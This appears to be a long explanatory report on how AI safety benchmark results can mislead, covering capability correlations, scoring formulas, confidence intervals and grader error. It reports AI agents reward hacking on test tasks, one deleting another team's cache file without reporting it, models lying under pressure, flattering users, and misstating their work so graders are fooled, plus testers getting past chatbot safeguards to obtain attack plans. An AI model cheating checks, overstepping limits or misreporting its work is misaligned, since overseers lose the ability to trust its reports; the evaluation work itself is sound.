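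Squaring the 82.2% correlation between ability and ETHICS scores suggests that differences in ability rank account for about 68%, rather than 82.2%, of the differences in ETHICS rank. The remaining third leaves some room for deliberate safety work. But ETHICS scores also had an 81.6% correlation with the amount of computing used to train the models, so a company could expect to climb this ranking just by training a bigger model.

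GPQA can be counted as a safety test because it was meant to help researchers study a real safety problem: how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. But its score only measures how many science questions a model answers correctly, and OpenAI used a version of the test to compare ability in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

The negative results mean that the more capable models in the study behaved worse. For instance, they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. *Safetywashing* suggests that the ETHICS results may differ because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, while the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measure how it tends to behave. A model that scores well on ETHICS may therefore still behave badly.

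The researchers warned against relying on such distinctions without measuring, because similar-sounding tests can give opposite results. For example, two of their benchmarks covered resistance to adversaries. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to trip up earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with ability. The other benchmark used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and had a correlation of −31.4%.

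### How the formula decides the answer

Even for one safety property tested on one set of questions, the result can depend on the formula used to calculate the score. Calibration is one such property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. This matters for safety because people rely too much on an overconfident adviser.

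One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's predicted probability and the actual outcome. Another is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which compares the model's confidence only with how often it is right at that confidence level. Lower scores are better on both.

Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A second model answers 90% correctly and always reports 100% confidence. It is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.10, but its Brier score is 0.1 × 1², or 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) Brier score because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

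When the researchers compared chat models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A company could therefore use the Brier score to present a more knowledgeable model as a better-calibrated one. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, since the model's knowledge then stays much the same.

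*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model labeled correctly had a correlation of only 16%. F1 is also flawed because a program that labeled every record "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

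### A control reported as a safety result

*Safetywashing* accuses one company by name. BBQ, a test of social bias, comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, a passage might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop and then ask which of them was bad with technology. The passage doesn't give the answer, so the unbiased response is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the passage gives the answer, and a model only has to read it. BBQ includes this easier version as a control, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

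The researchers complained that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported the control as a safety metric. They cited *Gemma* (2024), the company's report on a family of small open models, which lists both versions of BBQ in its table of safety results. On the control, which measures reading comprehension, the larger Gemma model scored 85.08 and a similar model from the French company Mistral scored 84.45. On the ambiguous version, which tests for bias, Gemma scored 86.06 and Mistral's model scored 97.53. The report concludes that Google's models "outperform competitors on 6 standard safety benchmarks", and the control is one of the rows in which Gemma leads.

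The criticism is fair, but less serious than it sounds. Google DeepMind printed the unflattering row directly above the flattering one, so an attentive reader could find the problem. The researchers also wrote that prominent developers "often" make this mistake, but cited only the Gemma report. The tally of six wins is harder to defend, because it counts a narrow lead on a control the same as a wide lead on a real test of bias.

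### Objections to the method

A safety score that correlates with general ability can still reflect real harm. A chatbot that knows more pharmacology will presumably recommend fewer dangerous doses, and it makes no difference to patients whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training budget. *Safetywashing* accepts that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but objects to calling this safety research, because a problem that shrinks on its own as models grow doesn't need scarce safety researchers. It argues that these researchers should pursue differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise safety more than they raise a model's other qualities.

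A company can offer its customers a real safety difference without improving safety beyond what greater general ability brings. It misleads them if it presents the result as proof of special care, or lets them think that fewer mistakes mean less danger in general. For example, the knowledge that prevents a dangerous dose can also help a poisoner. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and knowing less counts as safer. Scores on its biology section had a correlation of −87.5% with general ability, so more capable models tended to score as less safe.

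*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the study on LessWrong, where a reader called shash42 raised another objection. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have put more safety work into them, so ability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Somebody could also lower a benchmark's correlation with ability by choosing models that had received more safety training. The researcher adamk agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal link and might not last. A high correlation therefore shows that a company *could* use a benchmark for safety-washing, but not that a particular company's better score came from ability alone.

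Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much scores change. If every model scored between 90 and 91 on a safety test, their ranking could match their general ability perfectly, but the differences would be too small to advertise. adamk largely agreed.

A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a safety benchmark good either. Scoring models by coin toss would produce a correlation near zero. A weak model can also look safe because it isn't able to misbehave. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes 100 hard math problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 followed the wrong hint in eight of them and the much older GPT-3.5 in none. The researchers think this is because GPT-3.5 couldn't construct a plausible argument for the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the wrong hint 24%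 to 32% of the time.

The sample was also limited. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, so the study had fewer independent cases than the total suggests. All 26 were open models from 2024 or earlier. For technical reasons, the researchers left out of the main analysis closed models such as GPT-4o, the kind most people used.

### What newer models show

Later evidence supports the idea that one number can describe much of general ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 73% between pairs. The median is nearly as high, at 68%, for pairs of benchmarks in different subjects.

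Members of the same group later built a test that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured a model to say something false, for example in a press statement, then asked it about the same fact neutrally to find out what it "believed". They counted a lie only when the statement made under pressure contradicted the neutral answer, so an honest mistake didn't count. Among 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A quiz about facts would therefore have scored larger models as better, even though they tended to lie more.

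Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* how ability can be mistaken for safety. They asked 23 models to plan tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. A plan that leaves the knife on a table within the child's reach completes the task but is dangerous. They measured how often each model's plans worked and, separately, how often they avoided danger, whether or not they worked. The share of plans that were both workable and safe was very close to the product of the two rates.

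Llama 3.1 405B has more than 100 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 3B. The share of workable plans rose from 0.5% for the small model to 52.5% for the large one, but the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives the share of plans that were both workable and safe, about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one. A company could advertise that as a hundredfold gain in safety, though nearly all of it came from better planning.

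Three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, did much better, avoiding danger in 71% to 81% of cases. Zhang and colleagues could not tell why, since the companies don't publish their training methods. But the result shows that some developers have improved safety well beyond what comes with larger models.

Other studies have found mixed results. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between ability and good behavior was −44% among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, but −16% when the researchers expanded the group to 40. The correlation between ability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 8% to 34% in a similar expansion. Both changes could be due to chance, but neither result supports a simple rule that more capable models are safer or more dangerous.

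The finding on sycophancy may also be out of date. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them were sycophantic, but sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. Models became much more capable in that period, so a strong link between ability and sycophancy, in either direction, would probably have produced a trend unless the companies' countermeasures cancelled it out.

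*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday life, includes newer products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score but was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was more than a point lower.

Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more optimistic. It suggests that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. The post presents this as an intuition, hence the word "fake" in its title. This view is compatible with most of the findings above, because a model can follow its developer's instructions more faithfully and still flatter users or overlook a child near a knife. None of these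 studies repeats the whole 2024 analysis on current models, so the 2024 percentages can't be treated as facts about the products now on sale.

### From test scores to harm

Even a safety benchmark that has little to do with general ability may be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks by Cheng Yu and four colleagues, found that 81% tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. A company can do well on these and still be unprepared for a new kind of failure. Only about a third of the benchmarks listed the risks they left out.

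The review also found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which can count a rude remark and instructions for a nerve agent as one failure each. A company could therefore halve its failure rate by eliminating rude remarks, which would do little to reduce the danger. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

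Yu and colleagues propose multiplying how often a model fails to refuse a type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats. Despite the similar refusal rates, the model would therefore comply with about seven hateful requests in every 100,000 messages, compared with about one self-harm request.

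### Safer than its ability predicts

A buyer who sees a better safety score should ask whether the new model is safer than its ability alone would predict. In the invented example, a straight line fitted through the five models predicts the moral-quiz score at each level of ability. Model E has the highest score, 92, but that is 2.5 points below the predicted 94.5, while Model B's 85 is 6.6 points above the predicted 78.4. Relative to its ability, B behaves better than E, so B's developer has the better claim to have done something about safety. With so few models, though, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

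Few buyers will fit a line, but they can compare models of similar ability. In the robot study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both produced workable plans more than 99% of the time. Of those plans, 81.4% of GPT-5's and 56.7% of DeepSeek's were safe, a gap that planning ability can't explain. A developer can provide similar evidence by reporting one model's safety and ability scores before and after applying a safety measure.

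This comparison shows whether a company deserves credit for safety work, which isn't always what a buyer needs to know. E is still the best choice for a buyer who cares only about the mistakes that the moral quiz measures, because it makes the fewest. If the buyer also worries about flattery, the last column of the table is relevant too, where B scores 64 and E scores 45.

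## Differences too small to tell from chance

A chatbot can get a better safety score by luck. Suppose the company that advertised "half as many unsafe answers" tested each chatbot on 200 prompts, and the rival gave four unsafe answers while the new chatbot gave two. Those counts produce the 2% and 1% behind the slogan. But if both chatbots really fail on 1.5% of such prompts, their counts will differ by two or more in about half of such tests, and the difference will favor the rival as often as the new chatbot.

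A chatbot's test score depends partly on chance, because the chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions and because testers use only a few of the prompts they could have chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, as pollsters treat the voters they call. Miller, who was at Anthropic, complained that AI developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Error bars were "noticeably absent" from most question-and-answer tests at the time, though Meta had included some in its report on the Llama 3 models.

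### Putting an interval around a gap

If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* independent prompts, the standard error of that rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly how far the measured rate tends to be from the rate over an endless supply of similar prompts. For the new chatbot, *p* is 0.01 and *n* is 200, so the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for the rival.

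The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. For the two chatbots, the interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the new chatbot could be a good deal safer than the rival, about the same or slightly worse. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant.

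With 10,000 prompts per chatbot and the same two rates, the interval would be narrower, from 0.7 to 1.3 points. Because *n* is under a square root, a company needs four times as many prompts to halve the width of the interval.

The same formula applies to GPT-6 Astra's 7.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on OpenAI's computer-use test. If OpenAI used 42 tasks, the interval runs from about −3 to 17 points, and Fable could be the better model. With 1,000 tasks, the interval narrows to about 5 to 9 points, and the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

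Miller gives an invented example in which a model called Galleon loses to a rival by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual math test, but wins by 2.5 points on a third test. The coding test has only 164 questions while the third has 5,000, and Galleon's win is the only result whose confidence interval excludes zero. Someone who only counted wins would choose the rival.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheat by taking shortcuts that researchers had planted in machine-learning tasks. Adding a prompt about valid methods reduced cheating by 6.21 points, with an interval from 2.95 to 9.54. The researchers called this "statistically detectable but small", since the agents had been cheating more than half the time. A company that reported only the statistical significance of such a result would make it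 sound more important than it is.

### How often agents cheat

On December 1, 2026, the AI security firm Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

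Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8%. The scores were 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

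OpenAI could truthfully advertise that its agent cheats 80% less often than Anthropic's. Whether this reflects more than luck depends partly on the number of runs, which neither the tracker's front page nor Faisal's article gives. If each model had 1,000 independent runs, the standard errors would be about 0.3 points for Astra and 0.6 for Fable, and the interval for the 3.3-point gap would run from 2.0 to 4.6. Astra's lead over Fable would then be more than luck.

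### Many runs of a few scenarios

Runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If an agent cheats once when it has to free up space in a shared cache, it will probably cheat again in the next run. Forty runs of that scenario therefore provide much less information about the agent's general honesty than one run each of 40 different scenarios.

A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios, as Astra did, if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. One scenario could also account for the whole 3.3-point gap between Fable and Astra, if Fable cheated in about five out of six runs of it and Astra never did. In that case, the two models would have tied if Gray Swan had left that scenario out.

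Other results also suggest that cheating clusters in some scenarios more than others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports one model's results on Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, possibly in a different version. The model cheated in none of the five runs of some scenarios and in four of the five runs of others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a separate benchmark, still in development, on which Fable 5.2 cheated at an average rate of roughly 10%. It hardly cheated at all in most of the environments, and two of them accounted for most of that average.

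Statisticians describe clustering with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With *m* runs per scenario, *n* runs in total are worth only about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose each model had 40 runs in each of the 25 scenarios and ρ was 0.2. The 1,000 runs would then be worth 1,000 / 8.8, or about 114, and the intervals would be almost three times as wide:

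| Models compared | Gap (points) | Interval with 1,000 independent runs each | Interval with 25 scenarios, 40 runs in each, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 to 4.6 | −0.7 to 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 1.8 to 6.0 | −2.3 to 10.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | 5.4 to 9.0 | 1.9 to 12.5 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 7.6 to 16.2 | −0.9 to 24.7 |
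| GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 | 50.1 | 47.0 to 53.2 | 40.8 to 59.4 |

In the last column, chance could explain Astra's lead over Fable but not its lead over Grok. Even if every run of a scenario ended identically, so that each model effectively had only 25 runs, the interval for the gap between Astra and Grok would start at about 30 points. The 11.9-point gap between the two worst models is less certain than the 7.2-point gap between Astra and Neon, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the rate *p* is near 50%.

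A published interval suggests that the last column is more realistic than the one before it. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. By the standard error formula, this is about the precision of 140 independent runs. If Gray Swan measured Astra and Fable about as precisely, the interval for the gap between them runs from roughly −0.3 to 6.9 points, which narrowly includes zero.

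The only reliable way to tell whether two scores differ by more than chance is to calculate an interval for the difference between them. Astra's 0.8% lies below the whole interval for Opus 5.5, but that doesn't establish that Astra is better, because Astra's own score is also uncertain. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are tied, either. If two scores are 3 points apart and each has a standard error of 1 point, their intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero.

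Miller found similar effects in real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The multilingual math test's 2,500 questions are 250 problems in several languages, and the same adjustment nearly doubled its standard error. Miller concluded that some intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow because they left out this adjustment.

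A company can't fix this problem by running the same scenarios more often. With 25 scenarios and a ρ of 0.2, even a million runs of each would give only about as much information as 125 independent runs. Spreading 1,000 runs evenly over 100 scenarios would give as much as about 357. A press release that mentions thousands of runs may therefore describe a rather small test.

How much clustering matters also depends on the claim. Repeated runs can show precisely how often Astra cheats in those 25 scenarios. But buyers want to know about their own tasks, so for them the sample is the 25 scenarios, however many times each is run. The scenarios aren't a random sample, since Gray Swan's researchers wrote them and some share an environment. Even an interval that allows for clustering within scenarios is therefore probably too narrow as a guide to a buyer's own tasks.

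### Giving every model the same scenarios

Testing all the models on the same scenarios can make a comparison more precise. Some scenarios lead almost every model to misbehave, and others almost none. If Astra and Fable face the same scenarios, a selection with unusually many of the first kind raises both scores, and much of that increase cancels out when a tester subtracts one score from the other.

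Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question and then finding the standard error of those differences. The square of that standard error is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂, where SE₁ and SE₂ are the models' own standard errors and *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores. Pairing has no effect if *r* is zero, but it can make the confidence interval much narrower if *r* is high.

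In the clustered example, Astra's standard error is 0.84 points and Fable's is 1.86, and the interval for the gap between them runs from −0.7 to 7.3 points. With an *r* of 0.5, the interval would narrow to between 0.1 and 6.5, which just excludes zero. The statistical significance of Astra's lead could therefore depend on how often the two models cheat in the same environments. Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, so outsiders can at least look for such a pattern.

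If two companies test their models on different prompts, nobody can compare the models prompt by prompt. This is another reason to distrust comparisons that take one number from each company's system card.

### When there are almost no failures

The intervals above assume that errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve. This assumption works well when a test produces many failures and many successes, but the better a product does on a safety test, the fewer failures it has.

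If a model fails once in 100 independent attempts, the normal formula gives an interval from about −1% to 3%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for authors with a warning against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values such as negative error rates. Wilson's interval, which works better with small counts, runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. The normal formula makes the model look more reliable than the evidence justifies, since the true failure rate could easily be above 3%.

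The formula doesn't work when a test records no failures. When *p* is zero, the standard error is also zero, even though five successful attempts can't prove that a product will never fail.

A better method uses the probability of seeing no failures, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* independent trials with a true failure rate of *p*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be about 0.3%.

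GPT-6 Astra, for example, had no violations on OpenAI's test of overstepping limits, but if the test had 50 independent cases, its true rate could be as high as 6%. A business that gave the agent 1,000 similar tasks might then see 60 violations. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% would still be too large to explain by chance, since Sol would have failed 24 of the 50 cases.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, also produced an exploit rate of 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The worst of the 13 models had a rate of 13.9%. Readers need the number of tasks to know how far above zero Sonnet's true rate could be. If the tasks resemble one another, the rule of three requires the effective number of trials, which is smaller than the number of tasks.

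### Choosing the best of many results

Luck is a bigger problem when a company can choose among many comparisons. Suppose two products are equally safe and a tester compares them on 17 independent benchmarks, the number on the tracker. At the usual 95% confidence level, each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference by accident. The chance of at least one such false difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%, and the chance of at least one that favors a particular company is about 35%.

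If the company ignores statistical significance, it can expect to lead on eight or nine of the 17, and its marketing department can then mention only those.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple protection that divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 17 benchmarks, each confidence interval would extend about three standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The correction is stricter than necessary when the benchmarks overlap, and it makes real differences harder to detect. A company can avoid much of the problem by naming its main benchmark before it sees any results, or by publishing all its results.

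Companies can choose which results to cite even when every difference is real. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon best resisted prompt injection, with attackers succeeding in only 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. But all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more often than Astra and Fable. OpenAI and Google could each cite a true result from the tracker to call their agents the safest.

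The winner of a ranking has probably also been lucky. If 20 models all cheated in exactly 4% of runs, and each was tested on 114 independent runs, there would be about a 68% chance that at least one scored below 1%. If its maker advertised that score, customers would probably find that the model cheated more often than they expected. The models on the tracker clearly differ, since their scores range from 0.8% to 62.8%, but luck could still have improved the score of whichever model came first in a close group.

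A pattern across several models is harder to explain by luck. On the cheating test, the four models that cheated least were all OpenAI's, ahead of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If all six were equally prone to cheat, OpenAI's four would all rank ahead of Anthropic's two by chance one time in 15. This is suggestive evidence that OpenAI's models cheat less on tasks like these. But models from one company share much of their training, so the four results aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than it looks.

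### Mistakes by the grader

Reading thousands of long transcripts takes people too long, so testers often have another AI model decide whether an agent cheated. That model makes mistakes, and a confidence interval based only on the number of runs does not account for them.

Even rare false alarms matter when scores are low. If a grader wrongly accuses an agent in 1% of honest runs, an agent that never cheats will score 1%, which is worse than Astra's 0.8%. Missed cases matter too, especially if the grader misses more of them for one agent than for another. Suppose two agents both cheat in 8% of runs, but the second describes its work more deceptively, so the grader catches 90% of the first agent's cheating and only 45% of the second's. They will score 7.2% and 3.6%. The second agent will seem to cheat half as often as the first, and a larger test will make this false difference look more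 certain.

peralice came across a milder version of this problem. When the grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, they read the model's explanations and at first thought the grader had made a mistake. On closer inspection, Fable had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the grader was right. They described the research as tentative, and it involved only a few days' work, but it suggests that human reviewers can also be fooled.

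Testers can measure the grader's mistakes and report them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared AI judges of cheating on programming problems with human reviewers and hidden tests of the code. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, but we can't tell from this how well they handle unclear ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested its automated monitor on cheating that people had already identified. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it warned that the cheating rates it reported were lower bounds because the monitor could still miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat that it reported. This removes most false alarms, but it can't recover cheating that the software never flagged.

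These errors hardly matter for the gap between Astra and Grok. A grader would have to miss nearly all of Astra's cheating, or be wrong about nearly all the cheating it reported in Grok, to create a difference of 50 points. But a gap of 3.3 points could come from a much smaller difference in how accurately the grader judges two companies' models.

### When no difference appears

A small test will often miss a real difference in safety between two products, so an interval for the difference that includes zero does not show that they are equally safe. Skeptics can also misuse statistics by treating such an interval as proof that a company claiming to be safer is safety-washing.

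Suppose the new chatbot's true failure rate is 1% and the rival's is 2%. A test with 200 prompts per chatbot has only about a one in eight chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the new chatbot's favor. To raise that chance to 80%, the testers would need about 2,300 independent prompts per chatbot. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before running a test. Otherwise a company with a worse product could run a test too small to reliably detect the difference, find nothing significant and advertise that its product is "as safe as the market leader".

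To show that two products are about equally safe, testers first have to decide on the smallest difference that would change a buyer's decision. They can then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 1 point in either direction, an interval from −0.4 to 0.6 supports a claim of equal safety on that test. The interval for the two chatbots, from −1.4 to 3.4, doesn't support a claim that they are equally safe or that one is safer, because 200 prompts were too few to tell.

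Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's cheating test. If the interval for Fable's score is about as wide as the one published for Opus, the true gap could be more than 4 points in either direction. On the benchmark that peralice described, Opus cheated in roughly 30% of runs, three times as often as Fable.

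## Differences that depend on how the test was run

A large enough test can show that a gap between two chatbots isn't due to luck, but a different test may still produce a different gap, or none. The result depends on who the testers pretend to be, how many times they try, which version of the product they use and what they count as a failure.

In 2026, two groups published investigations of whether popular chatbots would help someone plan an attack. One found huge differences between ten chatbots, while the other got usable plans from all four it tried.

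### Ten chatbots and a violent teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, worked with CNN on the larger comparison. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers opened accounts in late 2025, posing as 13-year-old boys, and ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The researchers gave the chatbots clues to the danger, such as racist remarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports 720 responses in total, or 72 per chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly.

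Perplexity assisted the supposed attacker in 100% of responses, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, while the average for all ten chatbots was 12%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused to help more than half the time.

Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in "scope and statistical rigor". The scope was limited, but the widest gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Even if each scenario counted as a single result, to allow for similar answers within a scenario, Perplexity would have helped in 18 of 18 and ChatGPT in about 11. If the two were equally likely to help, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 studies.

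The figures are still easy to misuse. Claude's 76% and ChatGPT's 61% measure different things, since a chatbot can decline to help without discouraging anyone. The study covers only one kind of user, a child who makes violent intentions fairly obvious. Some of what it counted as assistance was ordinary information, such as a campus map, which a product built around web search may supply more readily than one built for conversation. Anthropic could fairly say that Claude discouraged these users far more often than its rivals did, but it would need other evidence to call Claude the safest chatbot.

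OpenAI and Google objected that they had introduced new models since the study. This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to current products, but it doesn't show that the new models do better.

### Four platforms that all failed

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that every platform produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded each time, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the testers got past them. The GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The platforms had assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

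The GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each a scenario and a letter from A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the agency tested each platform once and didn't reveal which letter stood for which platform.

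Nobody could rank the products from these results even if the GAO published the names. Two platforms were tested with the bombing scenario and the other two with the grid scenario, so a difference between Platform A and Platform C could come from the scenario. The time each attack took could also depend on the tester's experience. A single run is little evidence of how often a platform fails. If one platform failed in 20% of such attacks and another failed in all of them, both could still have failed in their only run.

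The four results together are stronger evidence. If such efforts succeeded only 10% of the time on every platform, a single attempt on each would succeed on all four only once in 10,000 times. At least some of the platforms must therefore fail quite often against skilled testers, though the GAO's results can't show which.

The GAO asked whether people could get such plans from products that anyone can use, and it didn't need to rank the products to answer that. A company that did badly in the CCDH study would therefore be wrong to cite the GAO as proof that all chatbots are equally unsafe. Anthropic also can't use the CCDH study to claim that Claude resists determined attackers. CCDH's researchers played a teenager who didn't hide much, while the GAO's testers used known techniques and had hours to keep trying.

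### One try or a hundred

Suppose an attacker succeeds against one product in 1% of tries and against another in 5%. If *p* is the chance of success in a single try, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ:

| Tries | Product with 1% per try | Product with 5% per try | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
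| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 17.7 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 33.1% | 87.1% | 54.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | 36.0 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

On the first try, an attacker is one-fifth as likely to break the first product as the second. After 100 tries, the attacker has probably broken both, and after 500 the first product has almost no advantage. The ratio between the attacker's chances of success shrinks from the start, but the gap in percentage points grows until about 40 tries, when it reaches 54 points. A company that wants to impress customers can therefore report either a fivefold advantage or a 54-point lead for the same product by choosing how many tries the test allows.

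The number of tries a test should allow depends on the danger. For a curious teenager who asks once and gives up, the single-try rates matter most. For a terrorist who needs only one good answer and can keep trying, a fall from 5% to 1% mainly delays success, raising the average number of tries needed from 20 to 100. That delay is more valuable if the company acts during it. If the company selling the product with the 1% rate bans an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has slightly less than a 10% chance of success. A test of the model alone would not measure this protection.

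The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success and one result doesn't affect the next. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may succeed sooner than the table suggests. But a model may also refuse some requests however often an attacker repeats them. For example, a model that always answers 5% of harmful requests and never answers the rest scores 5% on a single try, as does a model that has a 5% chance of answering any harmful request each time it is asked. After 100 tries at each request, the first model still scores 5% and the second scores 99%.

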